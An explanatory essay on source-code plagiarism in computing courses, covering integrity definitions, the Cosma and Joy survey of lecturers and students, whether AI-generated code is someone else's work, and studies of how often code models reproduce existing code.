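# AI-generated code, plagiarism rules and the limits of copy detection

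## What plagiarism in programming meant before AI

Source-code plagiarism means submitting program code from another source for academic credit without adequate acknowledgement. It is one kind of academic misconduct, which covers any breach of the rules on assessed work. Computing departments were dealing with it decades before AI could write programs. Cosma and Joy note in *Source-code plagiarism* (2006) that the first known software for finding copies among student programs dates from 1976. Students can now have an AI model write the code they hand in. People disagree about whether that is plagiarism or some other offence, and much of the disagreement concerns distinctions that teachers had already drawn for code from books, websites, classmates and paid programmers.

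Source code is the text of a program, written in a language such as Java or Python. A lecturer sets a programming assignment through a specification, which states what the program must do and may also state which outside material students can use and whether they can work together. Students write the program, often over days and without supervision, and hand in the files. The marker checks correctness (whether the program meets the specification) and quality, such as how clearly the code is organised. Software can do much of the correctness checking by running the program on prepared inputs and comparing the output with the expected answers. Courses in competitive programming, where students solve set puzzles, rely on "online judges" such as Kattis and UVa for this. These platforms now also check every submission for similarity to other code, according to *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection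 in Competitive Programming* (2025).

Some assignments also require design diagrams, documentation or a test plan. Laboratory and tutorial exercises may carry no marks, but lecturers still collect them to see whether students understand the material. In every case the work is meant to be evidence about the student. One lecturer told Cosma and Joy, "I am assessing them, not their sources."

A code-writing language model is trained on large amounts of text and code, and it produces code from a task description in ordinary words. A coding agent gives such a model tools to write files, run them, read the error messages and try again. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a human engineer some 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a margin of error from about 5 to 66 hours,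 according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. A weekly exercise in a first-year course is a much smaller job. In November METR reported that capabilities were still improving fast, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### The vocabulary of misconduct

An academic-integrity rule is a university rule on what help and sources students may use, what they must declare, and what happens after a breach. Imperial College London starts its guidance from values that include fairness, respect and responsibility. QQI, the Irish agency for quality in higher education, defines misconduct as any attempt to seek unfair advantage in academic activity or to help others gain one. Plagiarism is one of a fairly long list of examples in QQI's *academic integrity principles and lexicon 2025* (2025), which also includes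 fabricated data and impersonation in exams.

The European Network for Academic Integrity (ENAI) keeps a glossary of these terms, and its *PLAGIARISM* (2022) defines the offence as using ideas, content or structures without appropriately acknowledging the source, where people expect originality, and gaining an unfair advantage as a result. The missing acknowledgement is central. A student who copies a sorting routine from a website and presents it as her own has plagiarised. Naming the website in a comment, a line in the program written for human readers, would avoid plagiarism, though she may still have done something else wrong.

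Collusion is working together on an assignment that each student was meant to do alone. Institutions define it differently, which can change whether a case counts. ENAI's *COLLUSION* (2022) refers to "undisclosed collaboration", so two students who admitted to writing a program together would seem to fall outside its definition. Monash University's *Glossary of academic integrity terms* refers to unauthorised collaboration, which would include those students if the lecturer had required individual work.

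Contract cheating means submitting work that a third party produced for the student. The term comes from computing. In *Eliminating the successor to plagiarism*, Clarke and Lancaster monitored RentACoder, a website where customers posted programming jobs and freelancers bid for them, and identified 12.3% of the bid requests as contract cheating. They defined the practice as paying a contractor. Imperial's later definition is wider, covering "payment or other favours". Bought programs posed a new detection problem. They were original work written to order, so tools that search for shared text would not find them, as Lancaster and Clarke (2007) pointed out in *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites*.

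Unauthorised assistance is the broadest of these terms. It covers any help that the assignment's rules forbid, such as a tutor dictating the hard part of a program, whether or not the student acknowledges it. The University of British Columbia (UBC) lists such assistance under cheating and gives the example of hiring a tutor or another person to do the work. Imperial would call the same purchase contract cheating, and many programming lecturers would call the resulting submission plagiarism. The labels overlap, but in practice they differ in whether the charge depends on a missing acknowledgement or on missing permission.

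### Why code is harder than prose

Reusing other people's code is usually good practice in programming, whereas copying someone's paragraphs into an essay without quotation marks is rarely excusable. Nearly every program relies on libraries, collections of ready-made routines that the programmer calls by name, and nobody expects a footnote for each call. One lecturer in Cosma and Joy's survey thought such use legitimate with only implicit acknowledgement, or none. Students were less certain, and the comments that Joy, Cosma and colleagues (2011) collected for *Source Code Plagiarism* included the question of whether library functions need a reference.

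Teaching also puts borrowed code into students' programs. Lecturers hand out starter code, a partly written program for students to complete, and code editors insert their own templates. Cosma, Joy and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual Comparison of Source-Code Plagiarism within Students*, list both among the factors that blur the boundary between acceptable reuse and plagiarism. Many courses also teach object-oriented programming, which builds programs from self-contained components, partly so that programmers can reuse them. Students hear in lectures that good programmers reuse code and read in the handbook that copying is an offence. Both statements are true, but they leave students unsure what to do with a useful routine they find online.

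*Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* (2023) argues that these habits of reuse and collaboration make academic integrity hard to formalise in computing, and cites an earlier survey in which academics disagreed widely about when reuse is acceptable. Some automatic writing of code was already ordinary before language models arrived. Code editors offered to finish a line as the programmer typed, and the paper notes that this feature, called code completion, does not typically raise integrity concerns.

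The other difficulty is that small programs have few good solutions. Take an exercise that asks for the largest number in a list. In Python a beginner's answer will look much like this:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

A second student, working alone, might write this same program with `biggest` in place of `best`, since little else can vary. A third student who copied the program and changed that one name would hand in the same text as the second. Two essays on the causes of a war could not match this closely by chance. One lecturer in the Cosma and Joy survey thought that certain design decisions inevitably lead to similar code, given how restricted undergraduate programs are. The problem is acute in competitive programming, where many tasks have an optimal or canonical solution on which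 good students converge.

Similarity is weaker evidence of copying in code than in prose. Differences are also weak evidence of independent work, because a copier can rename variables, reorder statements or insert lines that do nothing without changing how the program behaves. Copying is still common. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* reports that teaching staff in one course of 200 to 300 students typically found 20 to 40 blatant cases each semester, not counting any they missed.

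### What 59 lecturers called plagiarism

Up to the mid-2000s, the few published definitions of source-code plagiarism disagreed about what was wrong with it. In 1987, Faidhi and Robinson described it as students copying assignments and transforming them with very little effort. In 1999, Joy and Luck described it as unacknowledged copying. A student who spent a weekend reworking a stranger's program without crediting it would be plagiarizing under the 1999 definition, but might not be under the 1987 one.

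Georgina Cosma and Mike Joy, computer scientists at the University of Warwick, surveyed programming teachers to learn what they meant by plagiarism. They published the full results in the 2006 report and a revised definition in a shorter 2008 paper, *Towards a Definition of Source-Code Plagiarism*. In November 2005 they e-mailed a questionnaire to 120 UK academics on a computing mailing list, and 59 replied. The 43 who named their employer came from 34 institutions, nearly all of them English. Most questions described a student's conduct in a sentence or two, and respondents could class it as plagiarism, another academic offence or no offence, or answer "don't know". They could also comment on each question.

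The sample is small, self-selected and from one country, and it records how teachers used the word "plagiarism", not what their universities' regulations contained. Several respondents noted that the name of an offence varied with local rules. The responses are still unusually detailed evidence of what teachers considered plagiarism in code before language models.

Of the 59 respondents, 58 said that submitting someone else's code unaltered and unacknowledged was plagiarism, and the other answered "don't know" and commented on legitimate reuse. Respondents qualified their answers more when the code had been adapted. Changing a few variable names still counted as plagiarism, but some lecturers thought that a program altered beyond recognition left nothing to acknowledge. Opinion was similarly divided on translation between programming languages. A mechanical conversion from C++ to Java, which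 are closely related, could be plagiarism, but taking an idea from a program in another language and writing one's own version from scratch probably was not.

Lecturers did not object to students discussing their assignments. Many thought it valuable, so long as each student then wrote the code alone. Of the 51 lecturers who answered the question, 32 would investigate suspected plagiarism even in an assignment worth 5% of the module mark or less.

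### The definition, clause by clause

Cosma and Joy assembled a definition from these answers. Under it, a student commits source-code plagiarism by reusing code "authored by someone else" without giving adequate credit, whether or not the omission is deliberate, and so passing the code off as their own. Respondents thought that intent should affect the penalty, but an honest oversight still counted as plagiarism. The definition also covers the student's own code from an earlier assessment that had already earned credit, though it cautions that reusing such code without acknowledgement may be a different offence.

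Cosma and Joy then spell out the three working terms. "Reusing" covers four kinds of conduct:

- copying code without alteration;
- copying it and adapting it minimally or moderately, which means that fragments of the other author's code remain in what the student submits;
- converting it to another programming language, where the verdict depends on how similar the languages are and how much work the student did;
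- generating it automatically with code-generating software, which "could be construed as plagiarism" if the assignment specification does not explicitly permit such software.

"Obtaining" covers how the code reaches the student, with or without the original author's permission. The examples are paying someone to write all or part of the program, stealing it from another student, collaborating on individual work, and trading code between groups doing the same assignment. This definition of plagiarism therefore includes contract cheating and collusion as ways of obtaining code. Cosma and Joy note that inappropriate collaboration may be called either plagiarism or collusion, and that plagiarism can occur together with theft, cheating or collusion.

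The simplest form of "inadequately acknowledging" a source is not citing it at all. A student should cite the source and its author in a comment within the program and again in the accompanying documentation. Inventing a reference, or citing a real source that does not match the copied code, is also inadequate. Cosma and Joy class these as fabrication and falsification, which can accompany plagiarism. They also include rigging a program's output so that a broken program appears to work, which fits oddly in this category because a student can fake the output of a program that is entirely her own.

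### Generators, self-reuse and permission

The clause on code-generating software is the survey's closest equivalent to a question about AI. The generators of 2005 were limited. Given a description of a database, a product such as JSPMaker led the user through a series of forms and then wrote the web pages needed to view and edit the data. In the scenario, a student used such software, deleted the automatically generated comments recording its use, and submitted the code without acknowledgement. A majority of respondents called this plagiarism, but in their comments they made an exception where the assignment specification allowed such software.

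The result is suggestive but needs careful interpretation, because the scenario combined two acts, generating the code and deleting the credit. A lecturer who objected only to the deletion would have ticked the same box as one who objected to the generator. The definition is broader than the scenario, since its clause on generators depends only on permission and does not mention deleted comments or acknowledgement. That clause also fits badly under a main clause about code that "someone else" authored, because Cosma and Joy do not explain who the author of generated code is. They come closer to an answer in their 2006 report, where they conclude that unacknowledged use of material created "by other persons or by software" can constitute plagiarism. On that reading, software can be a source in the same way as a person. But the respondents were thinking of a tool that filled in standard patterns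 and left the student to solve most of the problem.

Most of the lecturers who objected to a student reusing his own code did not call it plagiarism, because the work was his own. In the scenario, the student copied parts of a program from one of his earlier assignments into a new graded one, without acknowledgement and against a rule that forbade resubmission. Of the 59 respondents, 48 called this an academic offence, but only 17 of those 48 called it plagiarism. The other 31 chose "other academic offence". In their comments, lecturers wrote of a "breach of assignment regulations" and of fraud. Cosma and colleagues later explained that universities object to self-reuse because they do not let students count the same work twice.

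The other 11 respondents saw no offence or did not know. Some rejected the premise. One found it hard to imagine a course that forbade resubmission, and another asked whether the case could ever arise in programming, where teachers urge students to reuse existing code. Even so, roughly four in five lecturers saw misconduct in the case, although the student had written all the code.

The third result concerns a student who is open about what she has done. Where an assignment does not allow reuse, Cosma and Joy write, using another author's code and acknowledging it may be a breach of assignment regulations "rather than plagiarism". The honest student has still broken a rule. She has not misled the marker about who wrote the code, and the charge should reflect that. Applied to code by another person, the definition gives four outcomes:

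| | Source acknowledged | Source not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| **Reuse permitted** | No offence | Plagiarism |
| **Reuse forbidden** | Breach of assignment rules | Plagiarism, and a breach of the rules as well |

The lower left-hand cell has the least support. None of the survey's scenarios described a student who acknowledged forbidden code, so the clause is based on respondents' comments rather than a count of answers. The wording also softened between the two publications. In 2006, acknowledged reuse could be a breach "and not plagiarism"; by 2008, it "may" be a breach, and only where the assignment disallows reuse. Without that condition, a student who properly credited permitted code would have been in breach.

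Not everyone who teaches beginners accepts the distinction. *PasteTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding copied code in introductory courses, explicitly rejects the idea that students can avoid plagiarism by citing the code they copy, because such courses teach students to write code, not to copy it. The educational point is sound, since a beginner who hands in someone else's program, even fully credited, has shown nothing about her own ability. That is a reason to forbid the copying or give the work no marks, but it does not show that a student who named her source passed the work off as her own. Cosma and Joy's category of a rule breach already covers this case without broadening the meaning of plagiarism.

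### Where students were unsure

Most students believed they understood plagiarism, but many did not recognise it in particular cases. In a UK survey of 770 respondents that Joy and colleagues published in 2011, 96.7% said their institution had informed them about plagiarism and 98.3% said they understood the issues. When asked about particular cases, 93.9% recognised that copying code from a book without acknowledgement was plagiarism, though some were not completely sure. Only 48.6% saw plagiarism in converting a textbook's Java program to C++ without credit, and 62.4% saw it in two students collaborating on individual work. Fewer than a third thought that giving a reference that was probably wrong was plagiarism. Nearly a quarter would not say that reading books for ideas and then writing the program alone was acceptable.

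Fewer than 7% of students gave the expected answer that reusing one's own earlier code without acknowledgement is plagiarism. A panel of experienced academics had set the correct answers, but most lecturers in the earlier survey had themselves declined to call forbidden self-reuse plagiarism, so the figure is weaker evidence about students than it seems. Joy and colleagues also acknowledge that some students may have had a different offence in mind. The same doubt applies to the answers on collaboration, which many universities would call collusion.

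Cosma and colleagues extended the comparison to 984 students in the UK, China and Cyprus, but the 615 British responses came from the survey already described, so they do not confirm its findings independently. In each country, fewer than 4% of students were certain that reusing their own work without acknowledgement was plagiarism. On collaboration in individual assignments, 34.1% of the British students were certain of the expected answer, compared with 13.8% in Cyprus and 8.2% in China. Students who had been told about plagiarism during their course scored higher on average than those who had not, but both groups remained unsure about some topics.

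Nearly all the British students saw no plagiarism when the student in a scenario credited the source. Joy and colleagues suspected a general attitude of "if it's referenced, it can't be plagiarism", and thought teachers could build on it by advising students to reference whenever in doubt. That is reasonable advice about plagiarism, but it doesn't protect a student whose assignment forbids using the source at all. Such a student may think that crediting the source in a comment at the top of the file makes it acceptable to use.

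## Whether AI-generated code is someone else's work

The case for calling unacknowledged AI-generated code plagiarism rests on three premises:

1. Plagiarism is presenting another's work as one's own without adequate acknowledgement.
2. The code that an AI model produces is another's work.
3. A student who hands in that code without acknowledgement presents it as her own.

If all three are true, the student has plagiarised. Most of the dispute is about the second, because a model is not "another" in the way a classmate or freelancer is. How much this matters depends on what makes plagiarism wrong, and people who accept the same definition disagree about that.

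### Wronging an author or misleading a marker

A common explanation treats plagiarism as theft. Brian Martin of the University of Wollongong writes in *Automated plagiarism* (2026) that the plagiarist takes credit that belongs to the person who did the work. Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) instead call it an injustice in *The Provenance Problem*, because readers take up an author's ideas without learning that they are hers. Both are versions of the credit account of plagiarism, in which the victim is the author.

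If plagiarism is wrong because it deceives, the victim is the reader, who is misled about who did the work. According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), the American judge Richard Posner described plagiarism as academic fraud and held that the deception matters only when readers care about it. The reader of a student's program is the marker, who cares a great deal about who wrote it. A teacher writing in First Things' *More on Plagiarism* also considers plagiarism dishonest, because an assignment is meant to show the student's own command of the material.

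The two accounts usually agree. A student who copies a classmate's program without asking denies the classmate credit and misleads the marker. The accounts differ on contract cheating, where a freelancer has agreed to give up the credit in return for money. Martin argues that a paid ghostwriter can still be a victim of plagiarism, and points out that nobody excuses bought essays because the writers were paid. That is true, but the deception of the marker explains it better than a wrong to the writer, because the marker is just as deceived even though payment may have settled the debt to the freelancer.

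The deception account also explains a practice that Martin finds hypocritical. Politicians deliver speeches that their staff wrote, and managers sign reports that their subordinates drafted, usually without naming them. Martin calls this institutionalised plagiarism and notes that the person taking the credit usually has more power than the writer. This may well be unfair to the staff, but it misleads few listeners, because most know that politicians have speechwriters, whereas a marker does not expect a student to have had someone else write the code.

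*Plagiarism: Words and ideas* (2008) objects that allegations of deception are too vague unless they specify what false thing the reader came to believe. It argues that when a writer copies a few background sentences that contain no original contribution, only the label "plagiarism" makes the act look gravely wrong. It is fair to ask what the false belief is, and in coursework the question is usually easy to answer. The marker of an individual assignment believes that the student worked out and wrote the assessed parts. If a model did so, that belief is false and the mark is wrong. The objection does excuse many small borrowings, such as the routine lines that open a file, because a marker who does not care who typed them has not been misled about anything that affects the mark.

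Taylor (2024) argues instead, in *Reassessing Academic Plagiarism*, that plagiarism is wrong to the degree that it works against the purpose of academic work, which is to increase knowledge and understanding. A first-year sorting routine adds nothing to what computer scientists know, so for coursework the relevant understanding would have to be the student's own. Generated code can hinder that understanding, but it does so equally when the student declares it. Harm to the student's learning therefore cannot be what separates plagiarism from other misuse of AI.

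The deception account covers AI-generated code more easily than the credit account does. No classmate or freelancer has been denied credit, but the marker still credits the student with work she did not do.

### No one, a tool or a ghostwriter

Some students argue that using ChatGPT is not plagiarism, because plagiarism means taking someone's work and ChatGPT is not someone. *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* (Kreuder, 2023) sets out this defence, and the wording of some rules allows it. For example, a Greek law quoted in *Legal and ethical considerations regarding the use of ChatGPT in education* (2023) makes it an offence to conceal the contribution of "other persons".

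Kreuder, who teaches philosophy, has three replies. First, the dishonesty lies in claiming work one did not do, whoever or whatever did it. Second, it is unclear that justice gives any reason to withhold credit from an AI. Third, the people whose work went into the training data may deserve credit too. The first reply is the strongest, but it relies on an unstated change to the second premise, from "another's work" to "work that is not the student's own". Some researchers have already made this change. *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students excuse AI use in academic writing, cites work that defines AI cheating as submitting AI-generated work as one's own, without specifying whose work it is.

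The change does not affect the deception account, because the marker's false belief is about the student. But it defeats the credit account, because if work has no author, there is nobody to credit. It also departs from the words "someone else" in Cosma and Joy's definition, though not from their clause on code generators.

Another defence is that the student owns the code. In discussions that *Accused* (2023) collected from students facing allegations of ChatGPT use, one person advised showing the professor the terms of service, which assign the rights in the output to the user: "You can't plagiarize what you own." Others replied that people can plagiarise themselves, and that the conduct would be dishonest even if it were not plagiarism. Ownership also determines only who may use or sell the code, regardless of who wrote it. A student who buys a program from a freelancer, with all rights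 included, owns it outright, but submitting it as their own work is a standard case of contract cheating.

The most developed argument against the plagiarism charge comes from *The Robots are Here* (2023), the report of an international working group of computing educators. It considers three possible authors of generated work: the community whose material trained the model, the software, and the user. It rules out the first two, which leaves the user. It rejects the community because, apart from rare cases of exact reproduction, drawing on existing material to produce something new resembles ordinary reading and writing. It rejects the software because publishers, including Elsevier, Cambridge University Press and the computing society ACM, do not accept AI tools as authors, several of them because a tool cannot take responsibility for the work.

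If the user is the author, she has not plagiarised. The group argues that she has not colluded either, because collusion needs a partner with agency, and that she has not engaged in contract cheating. That leaves only the use of an unauthorised resource. The group compares her to a calculus student who uses a calculator in an exam that forbids it. Calculators are generally acceptable, and the offence is breaking a restriction that the teacher imposed to test a particular skill. The group still recommends that students state how they used AI.

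The conclusion about unauthorised resources is sound wherever a rule forbids using the model, but the argument about authorship does not show that the user did the work. Publishers want to know who will answer for errors, and a person can be answerable for work she did not write, as a manager is when she signs a subordinate's report. The group also cites the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, but her remark is about who should own the rights in the output if anyone must. The group's list of candidates also omits the possibility that a generated program has no author.

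The comparison with a tool works best for software such as a compiler, which translates a finished program into instructions the machine can run. A student who uses one has already worked out what the program will do and how, so nobody thinks the compiler did her coursework. With a model, her contribution can range from nearly everything to nothing. If she pastes in the assignment text and hands in the result, the lecturer wrote the prompt and the model wrote the code. A rule that makes the user the author would credit her with the program even though she wrote neither the prompt nor the code.

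Coding agents have made the calculator comparison harder to defend than it was in 2023. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a written specification and an empty workspace, much as a lecturer sets an assignment, and asked for a complete, installable project. The 186 tasks came from real projects with a median of about 7,400 lines of code. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed every hidden test on 67.7% of the tasks. An agent that succeeds has structured, written and debugged the program, which is most of what a programming course teaches.

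People who use models may still contribute to the work. Sarkar (2023), in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Creativity of Knowledge Work*, argues that creativity can lie in the process as well as in the finished object. For example, quicksort and mergesort are distinct inventions, although any correct sorting method returns the same list. He also uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to a person and ideas that are new to history. Coursework mostly asks for ideas that are new to the student, so a student who works out a well-known search method herself has done what the exercise required, while one who gets it from a model has not, even though their programs may be identical.

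Martin prefers to compare the model to a speechwriter. But a speechwriter can refuse a job, negotiate a fee or deserve thanks, and a model can do none of these. The working group's argument about agency shows that the student has not wronged the model, but the comparison may still hold for the marker, because a hired programmer and a model both supply a finished program that the student did not write. Some universities already count AI services under contract cheating for this or a similar reason. The deception account supports treating hired programmers and models alike, whether or not a model can be an author.

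### The programmers behind the training data

Human programmers wrote much of the code used to train these models, and several writers regard them as the real victims of any plagiarism. Sarkar has argued elsewhere that the people who provided the training data are the true collaborators in any "human-AI collaboration". Kreuder reaches a similar view through John Locke's theory that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. On this view, if programmers' labour is essential to the output, they own part of it, and claiming it as one's own is worse than ordinary plagiarism because it denies credit to hundreds or thousands of people.

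Kreuder considers the objection that a teacher's essay shapes how students write, yet the teacher does not own part of everything they write afterwards. He replies that people learn with some spontaneity, whereas a model's output depends entirely on its input. This distinction is weak because models usually select among likely continuations partly at random, and it is hard to see why randomness should remove earlier authors' claim to credit. A programmer's claim is stronger when something specific to her work survives in the result, whether a person or a model produced it.

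Martin proposes a new category, automated plagiarism. He contrasts it with institutionalised plagiarism and with what he calls competitive plagiarism, in which one person gains credit at another's expense. Neither term fits a model, which has no career to advance and no rank to exploit, but a model does draw on other people's work without adequate acknowledgement. Martin thinks that models seldom copy word for word, and more often reword several sources at once, repeat references taken from other works, or reproduce ideas without attribution. He says a student "plagiarises from a plagiariser" by submitting the output without acknowledging the model.

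Martin accepts that one can reasonably reserve the word "plagiarism" for humans, since models have no purpose or understanding. He defends applying it to models because their outputs resemble those of human plagiarists, and he draws on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats technologies as participants in networks alongside people. The analogy is useful for criticising the companies that build models, but less useful for deciding a misconduct case, because the model returns code on request and the student later makes the false claim about who wrote it.

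Some of Martin's points also support his critics. People often forget where they met an idea and think it is their own (cryptomnesia), and he cites research finding that references capture only a small fraction of the influences on a scientific paper. He exempts common knowledge, such as language and counting, from the need for credit. Much of programming is common knowledge too, and programmers use loops without crediting whoever invented them. If uncredited influence were enough for plagiarism, every programmer would be guilty, so the charge needs a more specific source.

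Earp and colleagues supply one in a thought experiment about scholarship. A researcher asks a model for a paragraph and uses it. Unknown to her, it closely follows the argument of an obscure 1975 paper by a scholar named Smith, which was in the training data and which she has never read. A programming equivalent would be a scheduling routine that reproduces an unusual method from a small open-source project. How much the user is to blame depends on how the idea reached her:

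- she may have given the model Smith's paper herself and failed to check it, in which case she was careless;
- the model may have found the paper through a search, which leaves a trail that someone could in principle follow;
- the idea may have come from the model's training, in which case nobody may be able to trace it.

Earp and colleagues call the loss of this trail the provenance problem. They do not think the researcher has plagiarised in the conventional sense, because she could not cite a source she did not know existed. But plagiarism normally gives one person credit she has not earned and denies another person credit she deserves. Disclosing the model's role deals with the unearned credit, but Smith still gets no credit.

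The model might have produced the same paragraph even if Smith had never written hers. Earp and colleagues consider this possibility and argue that influence comes in degrees. The Bible appears so often in training data that a model may well repeat it word for word, a well-known paper in a small field probably has some effect, and an obscure article may have none. They also admit that people pass on ideas whose source they have forgotten, as when a senior colleague half-remembers Smith's work. AI changes the scale of the problem and leaves no one to blame, since a model, unlike a colleague, cannot meaningfully apologise. Coincidental matches are even more likely in short programming exercises.

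Lemley and Ouellette, in *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (2025), think that critics who call generative AI a "plagiarism machine" may be right, though not in the sense the critics intend. Models rarely copy protected expression, but they reuse ideas from sources they are bad at identifying. Disclosing the use of AI is therefore unlikely to satisfy the people whose ideas the model reused. Another law professor, Brian Frye, replied in *Aspirational Attribution* (2026). He sees no evidence that compulsory attribution leads scholars to produce more work, and doubts that authors are owed attribution. He suggests that people should perhaps assume any idea a model produces is conventional wisdom, which nobody owns.

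Frye is surely right about a function that finds the largest number in a list, but his suggestion goes too far as a general presumption. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it without acknowledgement. They had been told to look for similarities, and a resemblance does not prove that the model drew on the earlier work. Even so, a knowledgeable reader can name specific predecessors for some generated ideas.

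### How often models reproduce existing code

The credit account applies most clearly when a model reproduces a particular person's code. Estimates of how often this happens range from under 1% to about 16%, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, gives the lowest figure, stating in its documentation that less than 1% of suggestions match public code. Copilot compares each suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with an index of public GitHub repositories, so it misses matches with code that is private or hosted elsewhere. The rate also applies to single suggestions, and a program may contain many. If each suggestion had an independent 1% chance of matching, about 63% of programs with 100 suggestions would contain at least one match. GitHub (2023) noted that matches cluster, so the true share would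 probably be lower.

How often a model copies existing code depends heavily on the context in its prompt. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, a model released in 2023, to write its own versions of routines from popular Java projects, each at least ten lines long. They checked the results with JPlag, a program that looks for signs of copying between pieces of code. Given only a routine's opening line and a description, GPT-4 produced likely copies of 239 out of 6,917 routines, or 3.5%. When the prompt also included the rest of the surrounding code, the number rose to 675, or 9.8%. When told not to copy any known implementation, the model did not show that it could recognise and avoid copying. Coursework can supply similar context, for example when a lecturer reuses starter code that earlier students have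 posted online with their solutions.

A close match may still be a coincidence. To account for this, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared two versions of the same model, saved before and after it trained on a set of functions. They gave both versions the opening of each function, with up to 250 tokens (basic elements such as keywords, names and operators) of the code before it. The later version reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word when the earlier version did not.

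A model can retain what a function does as well as its text. Meeus and colleagues also had a coding agent run each original function and its generated counterpart on about ten inputs, and counted the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results agreed. By this measure, the later versions reproduced the behaviour of a further 0.3% to 3.4% of functions in substantially different text. The extra training may have made the later versions better at programming in general, so the comparison is imperfect. The models were also fairly small, and within one model family the larger version memorised more. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) likewise found that most memorisation of code is inexact, so counts of exact copies may be too low. The memorised material included common text such as licences, but also some unique code.

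The highest figures come from Ding and colleagues, whose agents had no internet access while they rebuilt existing projects. Ding and colleagues cut each generated program into every possible run of 12 consecutive tokens and calculated what share of those runs also occurred in the original project:

containment = (12-token runs found in both programs) ÷ (12-token runs in the generated program)

Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% containment on 30 of the 186 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 25 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 (13% to 16% of tasks). Each of these models exceeded 75% on 8 to 13 tasks, and the highest value was 98.5%. Eight of the 13 models never reached 50% on any task, so heavy reproduction is specific to certain models rather than typical of AI-generated code. Heavy overlap also did not reliably lead to working programs. Claude Fable 5 did no better on the tasks with heavy overlap than on the rest,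 and the other two models did only somewhat better.

A model can score high containment without reproducing the whole project, because the formula divides by the length of the generated program, which was usually much shorter than the original. Ding and colleagues also had no untrained version of each model for comparison, but coincidence is a poor explanation when three-quarters of all 12-token runs in a substantial program match one particular project. In 2023 the working group set exact reproduction aside as extremely rare. It is no longer safe to assume this of every model for large projects with a public original.

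None of these studies tested coursework, and all of them started from code that was already public. A standard exercise has so many published solutions that a match with one of them is weak evidence of where the code came from. A newly written assignment has no published solution for the model to reproduce, though parts of a solution may resemble older programs.

When a model does reproduce a recognisable program, all three premises hold in the traditional sense. An identifiable person wrote the code, that person gets no credit, and the marker attributes the work to the student. The student may not have known that the code had another author, but Cosma and Joy's definition also covers unintentional failures to give credit. Tools can now help students find out whether code has another author. Copilot can link a matching suggestion to its public source, and *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes a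 program that searches the web for code resembling a model's output and reports the licence. Such a search can find a likely source but does not prove that the model used it.

### When a student presents the code as her own

A student who submits a file under their own name implies that they did the work. This claim covers whatever the assignment is meant to assess, but not every character, since markers know about libraries, starter code and editor templates. The table applies both accounts to seven ways of using AI on an individual programming assignment, set in an introductory course to find out whether students can write the program themselves. Unless otherwise stated, the student does not mention the model.

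| Case | Does it deny a programmer credit? | Does it mislead the marker? |
|---|---|---|
| Autocompletion finishes a line | No | No |
| A model fixes one bug | No | Only if finding bugs is part of what the assignment assesses |
| A model codes the student's design | Only if it reproduces identifiable work | Yes |
| A model writes the whole program from the assignment text | Only if it reproduces identifiable work | Yes |
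| The student rewrites generated code by hand | Only if identifiable work survives the rewriting | Usually |
| The student discloses a forbidden use | Only if it reproduces identifiable work | No |
| The student does not disclose a permitted use | Only if it reproduces identifiable work | Only if the marker had reason to expect disclosure |

**Autocompletion.** Martin does not count using a spellchecker or autocompletion as plagiarism, because writers have always had such help from colleagues and copyeditors without naming them. This reasoning holds for a variable name or the end of a line. But autocompletion in a modern editor can also supply a complete function, which may be the entire answer to a short exercise. Whether its use is plagiarism therefore depends more on what the software supplied than on the feature's name.

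**Fixing a bug.** If AI fixes one bug in a long program, the student's claim to have written it is still largely true. The survey in *The Robots are Here* found wide agreement among students and instructors that generating an entire answer is wrong, but the responses about fixing bugs seemed to support allowing such help in advanced courses. The case is less clear in beginners' courses. The report cites a review of introductory programming syllabi in which testing and debugging was among the five most common learning outcomes. If an exercise asks students to repair a broken program, a student who has AI fix the bug has had it do the assignment.

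**Coding a student's design.** Here the student decides how the program should work and the model writes it. The student has done real intellectual work, and repeated prompting may have taken hours. Sarkar compares such arrangements to conceptual art, where the artist plans a piece and treats its execution as routine. Whether the submission misleads the marker depends on what the course is meant to teach. One instructor in *The Robots are Here* would let students generate the mechanical code for a website if the goal was to learn interface design, but not if it was to learn to write that code. The introductory course imagined here is meant to teach students to write code. The submission is supposed to show that the student can both design a program and code it, so it misleads the marker about the coding.

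**Generating the whole program** is the clearest case of deception, because it misleads the marker about everything the assignment assesses. It is also the case that the credit account explains least well, because for most small exercises no particular programmer has lost anything. Someone who thinks plagiarism always requires a wronged author would have to call it a different offence.

**Rewriting generated code.** Renaming variables and reordering statements leaves the model's solution intact, as it would a classmate's. A student who studies the generated program, puts it away and later writes her own version from understanding is closer to one who learned a method from a textbook. She has written the code, but she may not have solved the problem. If the assignment assesses problem-solving, a marker who believes she solved it herself may still be wrong about something that matters. The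 lecturers in Cosma and Joy's study were similarly divided over human code altered beyond recognition. Rewriting to hide the model's involvement is easier to judge because it is meant to deceive.

**Disclosed but forbidden use.** A student who states at the top of her file that a model wrote the code, when the rules forbid using one, has broken the rules without hiding it from the marker. On the deception account this is unauthorised assistance, not plagiarism, and Cosma and Joy treat a student who credits forbidden code the same way. On the credit account, naming the model does not credit a programmer whose work it reproduced, so the student could, oddly, be guilty of plagiarising someone whom neither she nor the marker can identify.

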